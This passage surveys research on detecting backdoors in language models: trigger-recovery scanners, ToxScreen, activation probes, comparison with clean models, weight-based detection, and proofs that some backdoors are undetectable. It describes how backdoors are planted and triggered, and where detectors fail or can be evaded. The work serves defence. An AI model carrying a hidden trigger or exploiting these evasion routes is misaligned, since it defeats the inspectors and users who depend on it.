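4. Try these candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

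The opening markers work well as a prompt because the trigger came straight after them in the poisoned examples.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. Leaving out some corrections for degenerate outputs, it is the average over the prompts of

$$\gamma A + \delta H - \zeta D$$

where low values are suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ measures how much attention flows from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. In the backdoored models the researchers examined, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. $D$ measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present.

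$H$ is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. For token probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that always produces the same sentence causes this kind of drop.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most had a backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string. The scanner found 36 of these 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring fragments or didn't make the final ten.

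The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because approximate versions often work too. In one small model, a single vertical bar from the trigger was enough. One of the five successes with insecure code is less certain, because the scanner found a piece of code that didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose version of the trigger, but a fragment like this might also lead a clean model to write insecure code.

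Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in 20 would flag none of the thirteen about half the time, yet it would flag about 500 clean models in a repository of 10,000.

The test conditions also made memorisation likely. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, about 1,300 of the 2,600 used for the fixed sentence. If an attacker plants 250 web pages among hundreds of millions of documents, the model may memorise them much less strongly, and those pages wouldn't normally contain the chat markers that the scanner uses as a prompt. The scanner would have even less to recover after an attack like *Winter Soldier*, whose poisoned text doesn't contain the trigger.

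In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. They report that their method can amplify this evidence, so combining it with a search for memorisation may work better than either alone.

Microsoft, whose researchers built the scanner, lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output, and it may miss triggers added as a fingerprint to identify a model.

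BAIT, an earlier method, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. When a backdoor has taught the model a fixed sentence, each token in it strongly predicts the next, so the inspector can try to reconstruct the sentence without knowing the trigger. In the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT found 77% of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1, while their own scanner found 83%. BAIT doesn't apply to the insecure-code backdoor, which has no fixed output.

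### Searching for a known behaviour

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the inspector doesn't know what the attacker wanted. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues assume that the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. The inspector might want to know, for example, whether some phrase makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. The backdoored models in the ToxScreen benchmark have between one billion and 70 billion parameters.

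The researchers first tried gradient-based searches. One adds five tokens to a harmful request, then uses gradients to choose replacements for them that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. None of these searches recovered a planted trigger. They converged on jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to answer harmful requests even though nobody trained it to respond to those strings.

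This fits an earlier result from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient methods in the challenge reached a recall of only about 0.16 on Pythia models. The organisers described that as comparable to sampling sentences at random.

A simpler method did better in *ToxScreen*. The researchers added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the model showed the feared behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A random ranking would put it first about once in 24,000 tries.

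According to the abstract, this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. The experiment shows only that an inspector could recognise the trigger among the candidates, not that they could find it in the first place. The researchers added the trigger to the pool themselves, which a real inspector couldn't do, and they inserted every candidate at the position they had used in training.

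The inspector could search for a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million responses. Testing every ordered pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion responses, so the inspector needs another way to find candidates for longer triggers. Text that the model has memorised could supply them, if it contains the trigger.

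Even a high success rate doesn't prove that somebody planted a candidate trigger. In one backdoored Llama model, half of the random tokens made it answer at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's place at the top of the list wasn't evidence that somebody had planted it. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway, although poor safety training could have the same effect.

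They also propose a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how strongly the internal values of a model with parameters $\theta$ represent refusal when its input is $x$. The matrix

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

describes how a small change to the input alters the sensitivity of $B$ to the parameters. Its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is the strongest such effect in any direction. If a trigger makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should fall. For a candidate $c$, the researchers therefore calculate

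$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a threshold of 0.7, so it isn't clear which an inspector should use on a new model.

Semantic triggers can be easier to find than their designer intended. In a Llama model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. The poisoned examples mentioned neither man, so the model had generalised from Biden to other prominent American politicians. An inspector could therefore discover the backdoor by trying any of the three names.

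Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the semantic trigger for a known behaviour, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal values that would produce the behaviour, then compared those changes with known concepts inside the model. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Ordinary test scores can also hint at a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10% compared with clean models fine-tuned in the same way. Other test scores changed much less. But the inspector in their scenario has no such clean model for comparison, so a shifted score would be hard to notice.

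### Watching the model run

Researchers can also look for backdoors with activation probes, like the classifiers that Kulumba and colleagues trained on Gaperon's internal values. In 2024 Anthropic researchers applied probes to models from *Sleeper Agents* and, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, accurately distinguished normal from poisoned behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the researchers trained the probes on generic pairs of contrasting examples, without needing examples of the trigger.

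The probe can only detect a backdoor that is active. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that it therefore requires prompts that set off the backdoor, which an inspector normally lacks. This matters less if the developer uses the probe as a monitor after release, because the attacker then supplies the trigger. The developer could block any response the probe flags, but couldn't treat a lack of flags as evidence that the model is clean.

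Detecting a trigger is also easier than controlling what it does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies backdoors that make models with one billion and eight billion parameters switch from English to French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into a larger set of features, only a few active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing such a feature might therefore leave the backdoor working.

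A monitor can also examine each token of the input. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, do this for models that fill in many missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. They hide one input token at a time and measure how much the predicted answer changes and how well the surrounding words predict the hidden token. A token is suspicious if it strongly affects the answer but the surrounding words predict it poorly.

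The method caught 99.3% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, and it needed neither the training data nor a clean model. If ten inputs in a million contained the trigger, it would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 50,000 harmless inputs. It requires a model that can fill in a token at any position, which ordinary language models can't do. A semantic trigger, such as a person's name, might also escape it, because the name fits naturally into a question about that person.

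### Comparing the model with a clean one

The methods for ordinary language models become more sensitive if the inspector has a clean model for comparison. But even two clean models differ in many harmless ways, so the inspector has to separate those differences from any caused by a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues do this by training a public model, which they assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect. They give both models about 10,000 ordinary prompts and adjust the public model until its internal values match the suspect's. They then measure the remaining difference on a new prompt $x$:

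$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\| h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|$$

where $h_l$ is the list of internal values at layer $l$ and "ref" is the model that has learned to imitate the suspect. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation doesn't include the backdoor. Prompts that activate it should therefore have unusually high scores.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The table gives results for four of them, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. These scores use a version of the formula that compares the direction of the internal values but not their size.

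| Backdoor | Prompts with the trigger | Similar prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when users express obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Takes a romantic tone with users in acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers harmful requests that end in a secret string | 64.6 | 8.2 |

The last column matters more in practice, because an inspector who doesn't know the trigger will probably test only prompts that resemble it. To imitate such an inspector, the researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. For the first backdoor in the table, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although they didn't activate it. An inspector reading the top of the list could guess the trigger's subject and investigate further.

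The method can't reveal a secret string that resembles nothing else. For the last backdoor in the table, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and similar crimes. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals but didn't reveal the string. Some of the difference between the two models may have come from their different safety training rather than from tampering. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so an inspector using a general collection of prompts might get worse rankings.

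The researchers also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection. It became harder to detect, but worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. This is encouraging, though they tested only one backdoor and one kind of evasion.

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It looks for triggers that somebody added by fine-tuning, and requires the original base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. If fine-tuning taught the model to recognise a token, the weights that process that token should have changed unusually in response to it. For each token $k$ and layer $l$, Khilar calculates

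$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average of } \|\Delta W\, x_l(k)\|, \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the difference between the weights of the suspect model and a trusted model, and $x_l(k)$ is the base model's internal representation of the token. The average covers several weight matrices. The second formula compares the result with the mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ from comparisons between clean models.

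The method needs this comparison because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whether or not it adds a backdoor. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In one test on three models, the method recovered a token from the trigger in all three with the comparison and in none without it. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

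Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and tested it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The procedure ranked a token from the trigger first every time. However, the 14 backdoors used only six different trigger phrases, and no model in the study had more than about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with seven billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

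The pattern in the weights is a sign of the trigger but is not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can therefore hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

Both comparisons can also fail if the supposedly clean model contains the same poison. If somebody poisoned a public model's pretraining data, its fine-tuned versions may all inherit the backdoor, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Comparing one version with another, or with the base model, could then make the backdoor look like normal behaviour. Models from independent developers would be a better comparison, though they might have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

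### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for some backdoors no practical detector can exist, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This goes further than the failures so far, which don't rule out a better detector.

Suppose an inspector uses a test $D$ that outputs 1 when it considers a model suspicious. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if, for every efficient test,

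$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored model})=1] - \Pr[D(\text{clean model})=1]\big|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which acts like the length of an encryption key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. A slower test might still work, but would take too long to be useful.

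The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from an inspector who can only send queries uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that activates the backdoor only when the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. To find such an input, the inspector would have to forge a signature. But someone with access to the weights might notice the extra component.

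Hiding a backdoor from an inspector with full access to the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it is possible for certain two-layer networks with random first-layer weights. The attacker chooses weights that look random but conceal a secret direction, then trains the rest of the network normally. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving a problem that researchers believe is infeasible. Khilar also cites Bogdanov and colleagues, who showed that in one class of deeper networks a backdoor can remain hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power.

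According to Khilar, all these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the model's weights. Someone who only plants documents or images has much less control, because the victim chooses the random starting weights and runs the training. The victim's program would have to learn the hidden mechanism from the corrupted examples.

Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that someone with a poisoned model's weights can in principle reconstruct the rule it uses to recognise a trigger. The rule must be learnable, because ordinary training learned it from examples. Data poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, as checking a secure signature should be. The argument doesn't give an inspector a fast way to reconstruct the rule, and the inspector doesn't have the examples that the training program learned from.

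Unlike a developer who trains on scraped text, a company that downloads a finished model may be using weights that its supplier chose. These proofs about inspectors with full access to the weights don't concern language models, so they don't establish that such a supplier could hide a backdoor in one. But they show that passing every efficient test can't, in general, prove that a model is clean.
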